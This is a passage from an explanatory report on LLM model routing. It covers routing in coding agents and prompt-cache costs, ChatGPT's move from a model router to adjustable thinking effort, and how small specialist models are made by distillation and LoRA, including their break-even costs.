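| Oracle | 274 |

A table that assigns one model to each type of task recovers 21 of the 29 questions that the oracle gets right and the best fixed model gets wrong. Seven of the other eight are coding problems. Lee chose a table that uses the cheaper model when the better model differs between the two runs. It got 262 questions right for $3.33 a run, while the best fixed model got 245 right for $7.69.

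These results overstate how well the table works, because Lee used the same questions to choose its entries and to score it. Each type of task came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect quirks of the seven datasets. A product would also have to identify the type of task, though it can often do so from the button the customer pressed.

The baseline was unstable: five different models came out as the best fixed model under ten reasonable ways of scoring, and under the main rule seven of the 14 models were within nine questions of first place. Between the two runs, 5.37% of individual results changed. Lee treats this as a warning against reading much into small wins. That figure overstates the uncertainty in an average score, because the changes mostly cancelled out, with 115 results going from right to wrong and 106 going the other way. Still, on a test of this size, a router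 that beats the best fixed model by two or three questions might lose to it on the next run.

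## Routing inside coding assistants and long agent tasks

Grading each answer separately works better for a support chat than for an agent. Suppose a developer at the software company asks a coding assistant to find and fix the bug that made the billing system charge some customers twice. The assistant searches the code, opens files, edits one, runs the tests and reads the errors. Each step is a request to a model, and a long task can take hundreds. Every request includes the history of the earlier ones, and what the model does at one step determines what it reads at the next.

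A router can choose one model for the whole task or choose again during the task, or a strong model can manage the task and delegate parts of it to cheaper models. The cost of rereading the history matters in each design.

### What it costs to change models

A model computes many intermediate numbers for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. A prompt cache stores these numbers, so the provider does not have to recompute them when the next request begins with the same text. The numbers depend on the model's weights, so a different model cannot use them and has to process the whole history again.

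For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 for input that it also stores, and $0.20 for input it reads back from the cache, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Suppose the billing task has built up 120,000 tokens of history in Opus's cache, and the next step adds 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the list prices given earlier, that step would cost:

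| Model for the next step | History | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, history in cache | 2.4¢ | 0.5¢ | 1.0¢ | 3.9¢ |
| Sonnet 5.5, no cache | 24.0¢ | 0.2¢ | 0.5¢ | 24.7¢ |
| Haiku 5.5, no cache | 6.0¢ | 0.05¢ | 0.1¢ | 6.2¢ |

Haiku's input price for a prompt this long is one eighth of Opus's, but running the step on Haiku still costs over 50% more than on Opus. With only 5,000 tokens of history, the step would cost about 0.1 cents on Haiku and 1.6 cents on Opus, so switching early in a task can save money.

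Switching for longer spreads the cost of rereading over more steps. If Sonnet's cache prices are also half of Opus's, its first step costs 30.8 cents, including storage, and each later step costs about 2 cents. Each later step saves about 2 cents compared with Opus, so Sonnet needs about 14 more steps to recover the extra 27 cents spent on the first. Switching back to Opus may add another cost. In *The State of Model Routing* (Yan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), panelists from Cognition, NVIDIA and OpenRouter mention a default cache lifetime of about five minutes. If Opus's cache has expired, storing 120,000 tokens again costs 60 cents.

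A router can allow for this by requiring a larger benefit before it switches. A router developer who posts as adchurch describes this approach and says that the main loop of a coding agent typically uses one to three models. Switching also costs less when an agent replaces a long history with a summary, as agents periodically do, because this makes most of the old cache useless anyway. Yan and colleagues suggest changing models then. They also describe agents that send a routine background check to their default model about every ten minutes. A five-minute cache would already have expired by the time of each check, so sending the check to a small model would not waste it.

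### One model for the whole task

Choosing a model once per session keeps the cache intact. Factory, a company that sells coding agents, has a router that does this and claims savings of 20 to 25%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. But the first message may reveal little about the task. A developer may start by asking how the billing code works, then request a change, and later need help with a bug that appears only when two payments arrive together. A model that can explain the code may be too weak to fix the bug.

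*SWE-Router* (2026) describes a cascade that evaluates the beginning of an attempt instead of a finished answer. A cheap model explores the code for a few steps, and the router then decides whether it should continue. Eisele (2026) points out in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* that if the router escalates, the stronger model starts again from the original prompt, and the exploration still counts towards the cost.

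The choice of model can also go badly wrong on unfamiliar work. In *Agent-as-a-Router*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) built CodeRouterBench from about 10,000 coding tasks and the results of eight models. They trained routers on 7,080 short exercises, then tested them on 2,919 more of the same nine types and on repository tasks, in which an agent must navigate a real codebase and fix problems over many steps. The paper reports 176 repository tasks, though its total and most of its percentages fit 112.

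| Method | Familiar exercises | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Matrix factorisation (RouteLLM) | 46.2% | 8.9% |
| BERT classifier (RouteLLM) | 47.2% | 21.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model, 0.8 billion parameters | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 43.8% | 57.1% |

The simple trained routers beat Opus on the exercises but did worse than random choice on repository work. By the paper's figures, they spent roughly $10 to $17 on the repository tasks, against about $37 for random choice and $89 for Opus. So they had probably learned that cheap models were good enough for short exercises and kept choosing them. One of the cheap models, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved only 2.7% of the repository tasks on its own.

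The fine-tuned language model was trained on the same exercises and avoided the collapse, so not every trained router fails this way. ACRouter, Zhou and colleagues' own design, combines that model with a memory of past tasks. It runs the code the chosen model writes, records how well it did, and looks up the ten most similar tasks before the next choice. Its lead over Opus is no longer an argument for routing, because in an updated run a better fixed model, GPT-5.4, solved 75% of the repository tasks alone. The cost figures also ignore cache discounts, which matter most on long tasks like these.

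### Choosing again as the task goes on

Cursor, which makes a coding editor, launched a router in July 2026 that chooses a model at each turn of the conversation. O'Keefe and Volkov describe its two stages in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. First, a predictor called Compass estimates whether the user will be satisfied with the response, and turns that look easy go to Grok, a cheap model. The router then classifies the remaining turns by domain, task and features such as whether the work is mainly visual, and looks up which stronger model has done best on that kind of work. This lookup is much like Lee's table of task types. Sol did well at planning, Opus at database queries and Fable at debugging.

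A stronger model qualifies for a category only if Cursor is about 75% confident that it does better there than the cheap model. The system then picks the mix of qualifying models with the largest expected gain within a per-turn budget. Compass is only moderately good at predicting which turns will succeed. Users seemed satisfied with 96% of the turns it rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely.

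Cursor trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests and compared it with single models on millions more, counting the cost of lost caches. At launch, its most expensive mode came close to Fable on satisfaction for about 60% less. The saving per commit, a saved set of code changes, was smaller:

| Model or mode | Cost per commit |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $12.69 |
| Opus 4.8 | $7.34 |
| Cursor Router, Intelligence mode | $6.76 |
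| Cursor Router, Balance mode | $4.63 |

By this measure, Intelligence mode saves 47% compared with Fable but only 8% compared with Opus. These are the seller's own figures, but they come from a large live experiment, which is better evidence than a benchmark of a few hundred questions. The measure of satisfaction is weaker. Cursor counts a turn as a success if the developer moves on to the next task and as a failure if the developer corrects the agent, so a turn that introduces a bug can count as a success if the developer doesn't notice it. Cursor also tracks how much of the generated code stays in the codebase, which should catch some of these cases later.

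Cloudflare released its Auto Router in public beta on September 30, 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that weighs expected quality against token cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), it scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

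If Opus costs $3 per task and the router costs $1, using the router for 100 tasks saves $200 but produces ten more failures. The router is worthwhile only if each extra failure costs less than $20, and half an hour of a developer's time may cost more than that. Cloudflare reports a 68% cut in the bill for its AI code reviewer in *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026), but that figure combines savings from routing and from better use of the prompt cache.

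InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how a router can keep track of a request's stakes over a long agent session. For example, a developer might mention at the start that the assistant is connected to the live payment database. Forty steps later, the assistant proposes deleting the duplicate charges, and the developer replies, "Yes, go ahead." On its own, that reply looks simple and harmless. Staying with one model, as Cloudflare's router tends to do, helps in this case, but it could keep a weak model in place if the danger appeared only later.

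LiteLLM, which makes another gateway, measured part of this problem using follow-up messages that make sense only in light of earlier ones. When its classifier received only the latest message, it chose the expected cost tier 14% of the time. That rose to 47% with one earlier turn and 78% with two, then stopped improving, even with ten. By default, the classifier receives the three user messages before the latest one, each cut to 200 characters, and nothing the assistant wrote, so a warning from forty messages ago would not reach it.

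Giving a routing classifier more context can also increase cost. In LiteLLM's test on 21 command-line tasks, showing one classifier three messages instead of one raised the number of solved tasks from 14 to 16 and the cost from $12.86 to $18.58. A different classifier solved 16 with one message, for $14.34. Opus 5 alone also solved 16, for $19.74. A difference of two tasks is too small to establish which classifier is better.

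### Letting a strong model delegate

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, sells both a router and a system based on delegation. The router, described in Cognition's *Adaptive*, picks a model for each request and takes caching into account. Customers on self-serve plans pay the same rate per token whichever model it picks, which gives Cognition a reason to favour cheap ones. Cognition recommends the delegation system, Devin Fusion, for most users. In Fusion, a frontier model plans and reviews the work while a cheaper "sidekick" carries it out.

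Each model in Fusion keeps its own history and cache, so the sidekick does not have to reread its earlier work each time it gets a new assignment. The main danger is that the customer pays for the same file twice, which happens if the planner receives everything the sidekick reads. Fusion therefore passes file names and short summaries by default to the planner, which can open a file if it needs the details.

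Yan and colleagues say that small models are unreliable judges of whether they are stuck, so the planner checks the sidekick's progress, sometimes during a call that the system has to make anyway to keep the cache alive. Unproductive loops can cancel the savings from cheap tokens. In the same discussion, Alex Atallah of OpenRouter says that Opus performs about three times better than Haiku on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench at a tenth of the cost, but he doesn't give the model versions or explain how the costs were counted.

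Cognition reports these results on its own coding benchmark:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 62.8 | $5.84 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63.6 | $2.68 |
| Devin Fusion | 63.2 | $1.43 |

Delegating to a second model cut the agent's cost by 47% with almost no change in its score. The earlier move from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 had saved more, cutting the cost by 54%, which Cognition attributes to new cache pricing that made rereading cheaper.

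GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, a research preview, plans a workflow for each task. Models from several providers may draft, criticise and revise the code, or the workflow may escalate the task to a stronger model.

### Why recorded runs misjudge a switch

Stored answers can be used to test a router on single questions because the question stays the same whichever model answers it. They also work for a router that chooses once per task, provided that each model has completed the whole task. The method fails when the router switches models partway through a task. Suppose the small model opened the invoice file at step 10, and the log shows the file's contents at step 11. A larger model might run the tests at step 10 instead. Step 11 should then show the test results, which are not in the log, and every later step may differ too.

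Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how much this matters with two open Qwen models, of 4 and 14 billion parameters, on real software issues. The experiment stopped each run at 30% and at 70% of its length, rebuilt the files as they were at that point, and let the other model continue. A control run continued with the same model. This table gives the share of the remaining recorded steps that still applied, counting up to the first different action:

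| Point of change | Other model continues | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large, late | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small, early | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small, late | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, the first action differed in about three quarters of cases. The control runs also differed, especially those of the small model, because its serving software did not give identical results even with randomness turned off. Switching therefore did not cause all of the mismatch.

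Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether each switched run would fix the issue. The predictions agreed with the live results 97 to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In all five cases where a success was predicted or occurred, the prediction was wrong. These results are weak evidence of how often replay would misrank routers for strong agents, because there were only five such cases and the models solved only 0 to 3% of issues. However, the mismatch between the logs and the live runs does not depend on whether the runs succeed.

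Cursor estimated that routing had saved three large customers 30 to 50%, compared with the price of sending all their traffic to Opus 4.8. This estimate has a related weakness, because Opus might have taken fewer or more steps to do the same work. Cursor's live comparisons avoid this problem, as does the live half of *TwinRouterBench* (2026), which lets a router choose at every call while an agent works through up to 500 software issues. The benchmark's faster half uses 970 recorded moments, each labelled from actual runs with the cheapest adequate tier.

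Gonuguntla hypothesizes that routers should escalate hard tasks early and hand work down to a cheaper model late, when most of it is done. Prompt caching is a reason to escalate early, since the new model then has little history to reread. But it is also a reason not to hand work down late, because the history is longest then and few steps remain for the cheaper model's savings to cover the cost of reading it.

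## One model with adjustable thinking effort instead of several models

When an agent switches models, the new model has to reread the agent's history, which adds cost. A developer can avoid that cost by keeping one model and adjusting how much reasoning it writes before it answers. Between August 2025 and late 2026, ChatGPT moved most of the way from switching between models to adjusting the reasoning of one model.

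### The rise and retreat of ChatGPT's router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a menu that included GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "very confusing mess". On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced these models with two main ones and a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the two were gpt-5-main, which succeeded GPT-4o and answered most questions quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which succeeded o3 and reasoned before answering. Each had a mini version that took over when a user reached a usage limit.

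According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router chose between two models based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, how often people preferred a response, and when they switched models. The switching data comes only from people who know another model is available. OpenAI also said it planned to merge the two models into one "in the near future".

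In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the router had been down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to adjust when it switched models, show which model was answering, and make it easier to start the thinking model manually. Subscribers to the paid Plus plan could also go back to GPT-4o.

Many users resented losing control over which model they used, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. But their complaints are poor evidence about routing itself, because some users missed a model they had grown attached to, and William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that the main disappointment was that GPT-5 did not feel like a leap.

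In September 2025, after complaints that the thinking model was slow, OpenAI added a setting that let users choose how long it thinks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list Standard and Extended for Plus subscribers, and also Light and Heavy for subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. Standard became the default for Plus subscribers, who had previously been getting Extended.

The router got more people to use reasoning. Before it launched, users had to choose reasoning deliberately. Soon after the launch, Altman reported that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. However, the figures don't measure how often the extra reasoning improved an answer, and they may include people who selected reasoning by hand while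 trying out the new model.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder also reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the router had reduced the number of daily users because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also cost more, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the removal as a way to save money.

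These explanations could all be true, and none of them implies that the router misclassified questions by difficulty. It may have given too little weight to cost and waiting time in the usual router score. OpenAI could have corrected that by switching to reasoning less often. It removed the router instead, perhaps because few free requests justified the cost of reasoning.

Paying users kept the router for another nine months. In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* found that it was still on by default. In August, Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider for thinking effort. On September 14, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching from quick answers to reasoning on both plans. ChatGPT can still switch for safety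 reasons, as it once did for users in distress.

### How ChatGPT chooses now

This is how ordinary chats worked in early December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and its pages for business customers:

| Plan | Model | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna, the smallest model | Instant, or a Think button |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | Instant, Medium or High |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting | Instant to Extra High, or Pro |
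| Business | as for Pro | as for Pro, and ChatGPT can add reasoning to Instant |
| Enterprise | as for Pro | as for Pro, depending on the employer's settings |

OpenAI is replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 at every level except Pro. According to the October release notes, free users get GPT-6 Luna, but the help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them.

OpenAI has largely carried out the merger it planned in 2025, since one named model now covers every setting from Instant to Extra High. But versions with the same name may have different weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, distinguishes the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in chat from the July version that was still running in OpenAI's coding and office tools. It also reports safety results at the lowest effort and tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest.

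ChatGPT still chooses the model or the effort automatically in some cases. In Business accounts, it can add reasoning while Instant is selected, unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Enterprise accounts no longer have this feature, except those with a special arrangement for medical questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 at Medium effort.

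For most people, the subscription now determines the model. This is a very coarse form of routing, since free users' questions go to Luna and Plus subscribers' questions go to Sol regardless of difficulty.

### How one model learns to do both

A hybrid reasoning model is one set of weights that can either write out its reasoning in a marked section before the answer or skip that section. Alibaba's Qwen team explained how to train one in its May 2025 technical report on the open Qwen3 models.

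The team first trained its largest models on long worked solutions. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on problems with checkable answers. The third stage taught the models to also answer immediately, using a mix of examples. Some contained a command to think and a full reasoning section, while others contained a command not to think and an empty reasoning section. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general tasks, including obeying these commands.

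Both modes use the same weights. A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so it will probably answer immediately if the working section is empty. After ten pages of working, the same weights give different probabilities because the model can draw on the intermediate results.

### Ways of setting the effort

A token budget is the most direct control. In Qwen3, the software running the model counts the reasoning tokens and, at the limit, inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now. The Qwen team had not specifically trained the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, but found that it could. *R2-ROUTER* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists the available budgets as 1,000 to 128,000 tokens for Anthropic's models, 128 to 32,000 for Gemini 2.5, and 1 to 82,000 for Qwen3. A budget limits the cost of a call, but someone has to guess how much reasoning the request needs,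 and the model may be cut off just before it reaches the solution.

With named levels, the developer trains the model to associate a word such as "high" with longer reasoning. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, for example, take the level from a line in their instructions. The word does not specify a length, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* warn that thinking times are not comparable across models because OpenAI tunes each model separately.

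A provider can also change how much thinking a level gives without renaming it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced thinking time for Standard and Light because users preferred faster responses, and reduced it for Extended by mistake. It restored Extended on February 4. A company that had tuned its own router to one of these levels would have had to measure quality and cost again.

The model can also set its own thinking effort. GPT-5.1 Instant, from November 2025, reasoned briefly on harder questions even when the router had chosen the quick model. Such a model can use more evidence than a router, because it can start on a problem and stop if the problem turns out to be easy. It also wastes less computation than a cascade, because it can build on its earlier work. But confident mistakes are a problem here too, because they make the model stop too early.

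### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6, and Qwen's detour

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, arguing that reasoning should be part of a general model and not a separate product. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 followed in April. All three let developers set a thinking budget. Later models relied more on thinking levels and on the model's judgment. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has named levels, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can decide when to think, with the level as guidance. GPT-6 Astra also has named levels, and current Claude models let customers adjust the effort too.

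People now also state effort settings when they compare models, because cost figures are hard to interpret without them. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that completing one benchmark cost $1,294 with GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort, $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro at high effort and $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Qwen briefly abandoned hybrid thinking. In July 2025, the team announced that it would instead train separate models for quick answers and for reasoning, to get the best possible quality. The team had already reported in its technical report that the thinking mode scored slightly lower on difficult mathematics and programming tasks after the last two training stages. It suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the mode's specialised ability.

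The separate models scored higher than the hybrid, but the team had also extended their training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating them. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is again a single model that thinks by default and can answer without thinking. This suggests that combining the modes can lower quality somewhat, and that a developer may later find the tradeoff acceptable.

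### Cost, context and serving

Take the letter of complaint from the first example, with 2,000 input tokens and a reply of 400. At current list prices, the cost depends on the reasoning as follows:

| Reasoning tokens | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6¢ | 0.8¢ | 0.04¢ |
| 2,000 | 5.6¢ | 2.8¢ | 0.14¢ |
| 20,000 | 41.6¢ | 20.8¢ | 1.04¢ |

Effort changes the cost of an Opus call by a factor of 26, while moving from Opus to Sonnet only halves it. Between neighbouring tiers, effort can therefore affect cost more than the choice of model does. But Haiku with 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs less than Opus with none. A large model costs more per token than a small one at any effort setting, and it has some knowledge that the small model lacks even at high effort.

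Keeping one model can also preserve the prompt cache, but only if the provider can change the effort level without altering earlier text. In gpt-oss, the level appears near the start of the prompt, so changing it invalidates everything cached after that point. If this happened to the coding agent with the long history, caching the history again on Opus 5.5 would cost more than having Sonnet read it.

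Users may notice differences in style more than differences in cost. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that raising the effort should feel like the same model taking longer, without a change of tone. Two separately trained models can differ in tone or contradict each other within one conversation.

A provider with separate quick and reasoning models also has to divide its hardware between them. When reasoning use among Plus subscribers more than tripled, a division planned for the old demand would have left the reasoning model with far too little. A hybrid model can serve both kinds of request on the same machines, although reasoning requests still occupy them for longer.

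Separate models do have an advantage in maintenance. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman that a developer can upgrade one model without disturbing the others or retraining a giant one. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of TensorOpera, expects developers to alternate between routing among specialised models and consolidating them. OpenAI and Qwen have both changed direction, which fits his forecast.

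Both approaches still require judging how hard a request is. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* expresses doubt that five effort levels will help, since users largely ignored the older model switcher. The usage figures from 2025 support that doubt. Users who never touch the slider get the default, and whether that is enough for a hard question depends on how well the model decides when to think.

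### Choosing a model and a length together

Most routers assign each model one predicted quality and one predicted cost for a request. Xue and colleagues point out that both depend on how much the model writes. Their router, R2-Router, therefore chooses a model and an output length at the same time. In invented figures, suppose the options for one request are:

| Option | Chance of a right answer | Cost | Score at λ = 5 |
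|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, usual length | 60% | 1¢ | 55 |
| Large model, usual length | 90% | 10¢ | 40 |
| Large model, short answer | 80% | 2¢ | 70 |

An ordinary router compares only the first two options and picks the small model. R2-Router also considers the third and picks the large model, with an instruction to stay within a token limit.

To train the router, Xue and colleagues ran 15 open models on 30,968 requests, at 15 length limits from 10 to 4,000 tokens and once with no length instruction. This produced about 7.4 million answers, which another language model graded. They then trained a separate small network for each model and length to predict the grade from an embedding of the request. The router reached an average quality of 0.8 out of 1 at a fourth to a fifth of the cost of earlier routers.

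Asking for shorter answers was not enough to produce this saving. When Xue and colleagues added a request for brevity to two earlier routers, matching the quality of the most accurate model still cost 68 to 70% as much as using that model, compared with 25% for R2-Router. The earlier routers still rejected large models as too expensive because they did not account for the shorter answers.

The prices in this test favoured the method. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, cost $0.54 per million output tokens, and Qwen3-0.6B, with about 400 times fewer parameters, cost $0.46. With so small a price gap, shortening the large model's answers is an easy way to save money. Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so it would have to use a fortieth of the tokens to match Haiku's output cost.

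Adding lengths to the choice can never make the best available option worse, but with 240 options instead of 15, there are more chances that an error in a predicted score makes one look better than it is. The extra options also need labels, although Xue and colleagues found that six to eight lengths per model gave nearly the same result as 16. They estimate that adding a new commercial model costs under $50 in calls and takes about half an hour of training.

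The R2-Router paper also applied its method to thinking budgets, using models that included Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B. R2-Router then scored 71.6 on RouterArena, the public leaderboard, compared with 66.9 for MIRT and 63.9 for CARROT. CARROT's score matches its entry on the original leaderboard, so it may have been choosing from an older pool of models, and some of R2-Router's lead could come from having better ones. The experiment still shows that a router can choose the effort level as well as the model.

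### Which kind of routing effort settings have replaced

In ChatGPT, an effort setting has replaced the choice between a quick model and a reasoning model of similar rank. Luna, Sol and Astra remain separate models with different prices, so the setting has not replaced all routing within the family. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reports that paying users choose both a model and a reasoning level, which gives them more combinations to consider than the old Auto mode did.

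Effort settings have even less effect on routing between different companies' models. Adjustable effort was already common when Cursor and Cloudflare launched their routers. Changing a cheap model's effort setting cannot give it the strengths of another developer's model in planning or database work. Adjustable effort gives such routers more options to choose from. Three models with five effort levels each make 15 options, each with its own cost and quality to measure.

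## How small specialist models are made and where they are used

Lowering a general model's effort shortens its output but leaves the price of each token unchanged. A company with one high-volume task, such as sorting support messages into categories, can also cut the price per token by training a small model for that task. These specialist models usually learn from a larger model through distillation.

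### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). The probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers also help the student learn, because they contain information that the correct label alone omits. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good model gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it gives "carrot".

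A classifier computes a score *zᵢ* for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues use a temperature *T* in this step:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T), summed over all labels j

Suppose a teacher model scores the complaint about the double charge 6 for "billing", 3 for "refund" and 0 for "login". At the normal temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which gives the student a stronger signal that the message is more like a refund request than a login problem. Hinton and colleagues call these flatter probabilities soft targets.

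The teacher produces soft targets *pᵢ* for every training example. The student computes its own probabilities *qᵢ* at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

loss = T² × [−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ] + w × [−log q(correct label) at T = 1]

The first term is smallest when the student matches the teacher. The second rewards the student for predicting the correct label, when that label is known, and usually works best with a small weight *w*. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of about *T²*, and multiplying by *T²* restores it. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

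On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when trained with soft targets from the large one. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its overall bias against answering "3", it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on other digits.

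### Training on the teacher's text

For a language model, the labels are all the tokens that could come next. Matching the teacher's probabilities at every position requires access to those probabilities, which a company that buys the teacher by the call may not have. It can train the student on the teacher's text instead. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this for translation: they had the teacher translate the training set, then trained the student on the results. For an answer with tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the loss is:

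loss = −Σ log q(yₜ, given the request and the earlier tokens)

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, applied to text generated by the teacher. *SelfCue* (2026) compared the two methods for a model that writes reports on CT scans and found that the choice of method made almost no difference to the students, while the choice of training reports mattered far more.

Both methods train the student on text that the teacher or a person wrote, but in use the student has to continue its own text. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes how an early mistake can then put the student in a situation that never came up in training, which leads to further mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen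 team on a mathematics contest, where this method raised a small model's score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

### What the student loses

Training for one task changes weights that the model also uses for others. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that retraining all the weights of Qwen3-8B on chemistry greatly improved its performance on the trained task but severely reduced it on others. Performance can also drop on closely related tasks. In *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026), small models were trained to predict a larger model's translations, and many became worse at predicting its stories.

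Training a small model for a specialist task can damage its general abilities only slightly. When *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to act as an agent, the model's MMLU score fell from 72.7% to 71.3%, but its average over four general benchmarks rose a little. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduces forgetting. A small model that has already learned from a very large dataset may still lack the spare capacity to learn new material without overwriting some of what it knows.

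A model that only sorts support messages can forget chemistry without doing its job worse, as long as the router sends it only support messages. Forgetting can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which matters more if the public can write to the model directly.

### Adapters

A company with 50 tasks doesn't need 50 complete models. The most common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two thin tables, *A* and *B*. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) gives the layer's new output as:

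y′ = xW + xAB

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank lets the adapter learn more.

According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), *N* specialists need enough memory for one base model plus *N* adapters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB. If each adapter takes 0.34 GB, the size *Scute* (2026) gives for rank 64, then 50 specialists need 33 GB, compared with 800 GB for 50 full models.

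The specialists can share computing time as well as memory. The server computes *xW* for a batch of requests together, then adds each request's own *xAB*. With smaller adapters of a few megabytes each, *Scute* kept specialists for 1,024 customers on a single GPU. Sharing gets harder when adapters differ in rank or a few of them receive most of the traffic. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reduced the number of GPUs needed by up to 50% by placing adapters according to rank and demand.

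### When a specialist pays for itself

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, describes software that helps home-care agencies fill shifts by asking GPT-5.4-nano whether each caregiver is suitable. A thousand decisions cost $1.90 to $7.70, depending on how much of the prompt is in the cache. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters would cost $0.19 to $0.38, but only on a GPU that is busy all the time. A rented GPU costs the same when it is idle, so the comparison depends on volume:

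break-even calls per month = (monthly hosting + (labelling + training) ÷ months in use) ÷ saving per call

Suppose labelling costs $4,000, training and testing cost $8,000 including staff time, the model stays in use for a year, and a GPU costs $1,500 a month. The fixed cost is $2,500 a month. If the general model costs $5 per 1,000 calls, each call sent to the specialist instead saves half a cent, and the specialist breaks even at 500,000 calls a month. By Wang's figures, one GPU could handle roughly 4 to 8 million calls a month, so at break-even it would be idle about 90% of the time.

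A price cut in the general model moves the break-even point:

| General model, per 1,000 calls | Break-even calls per month |
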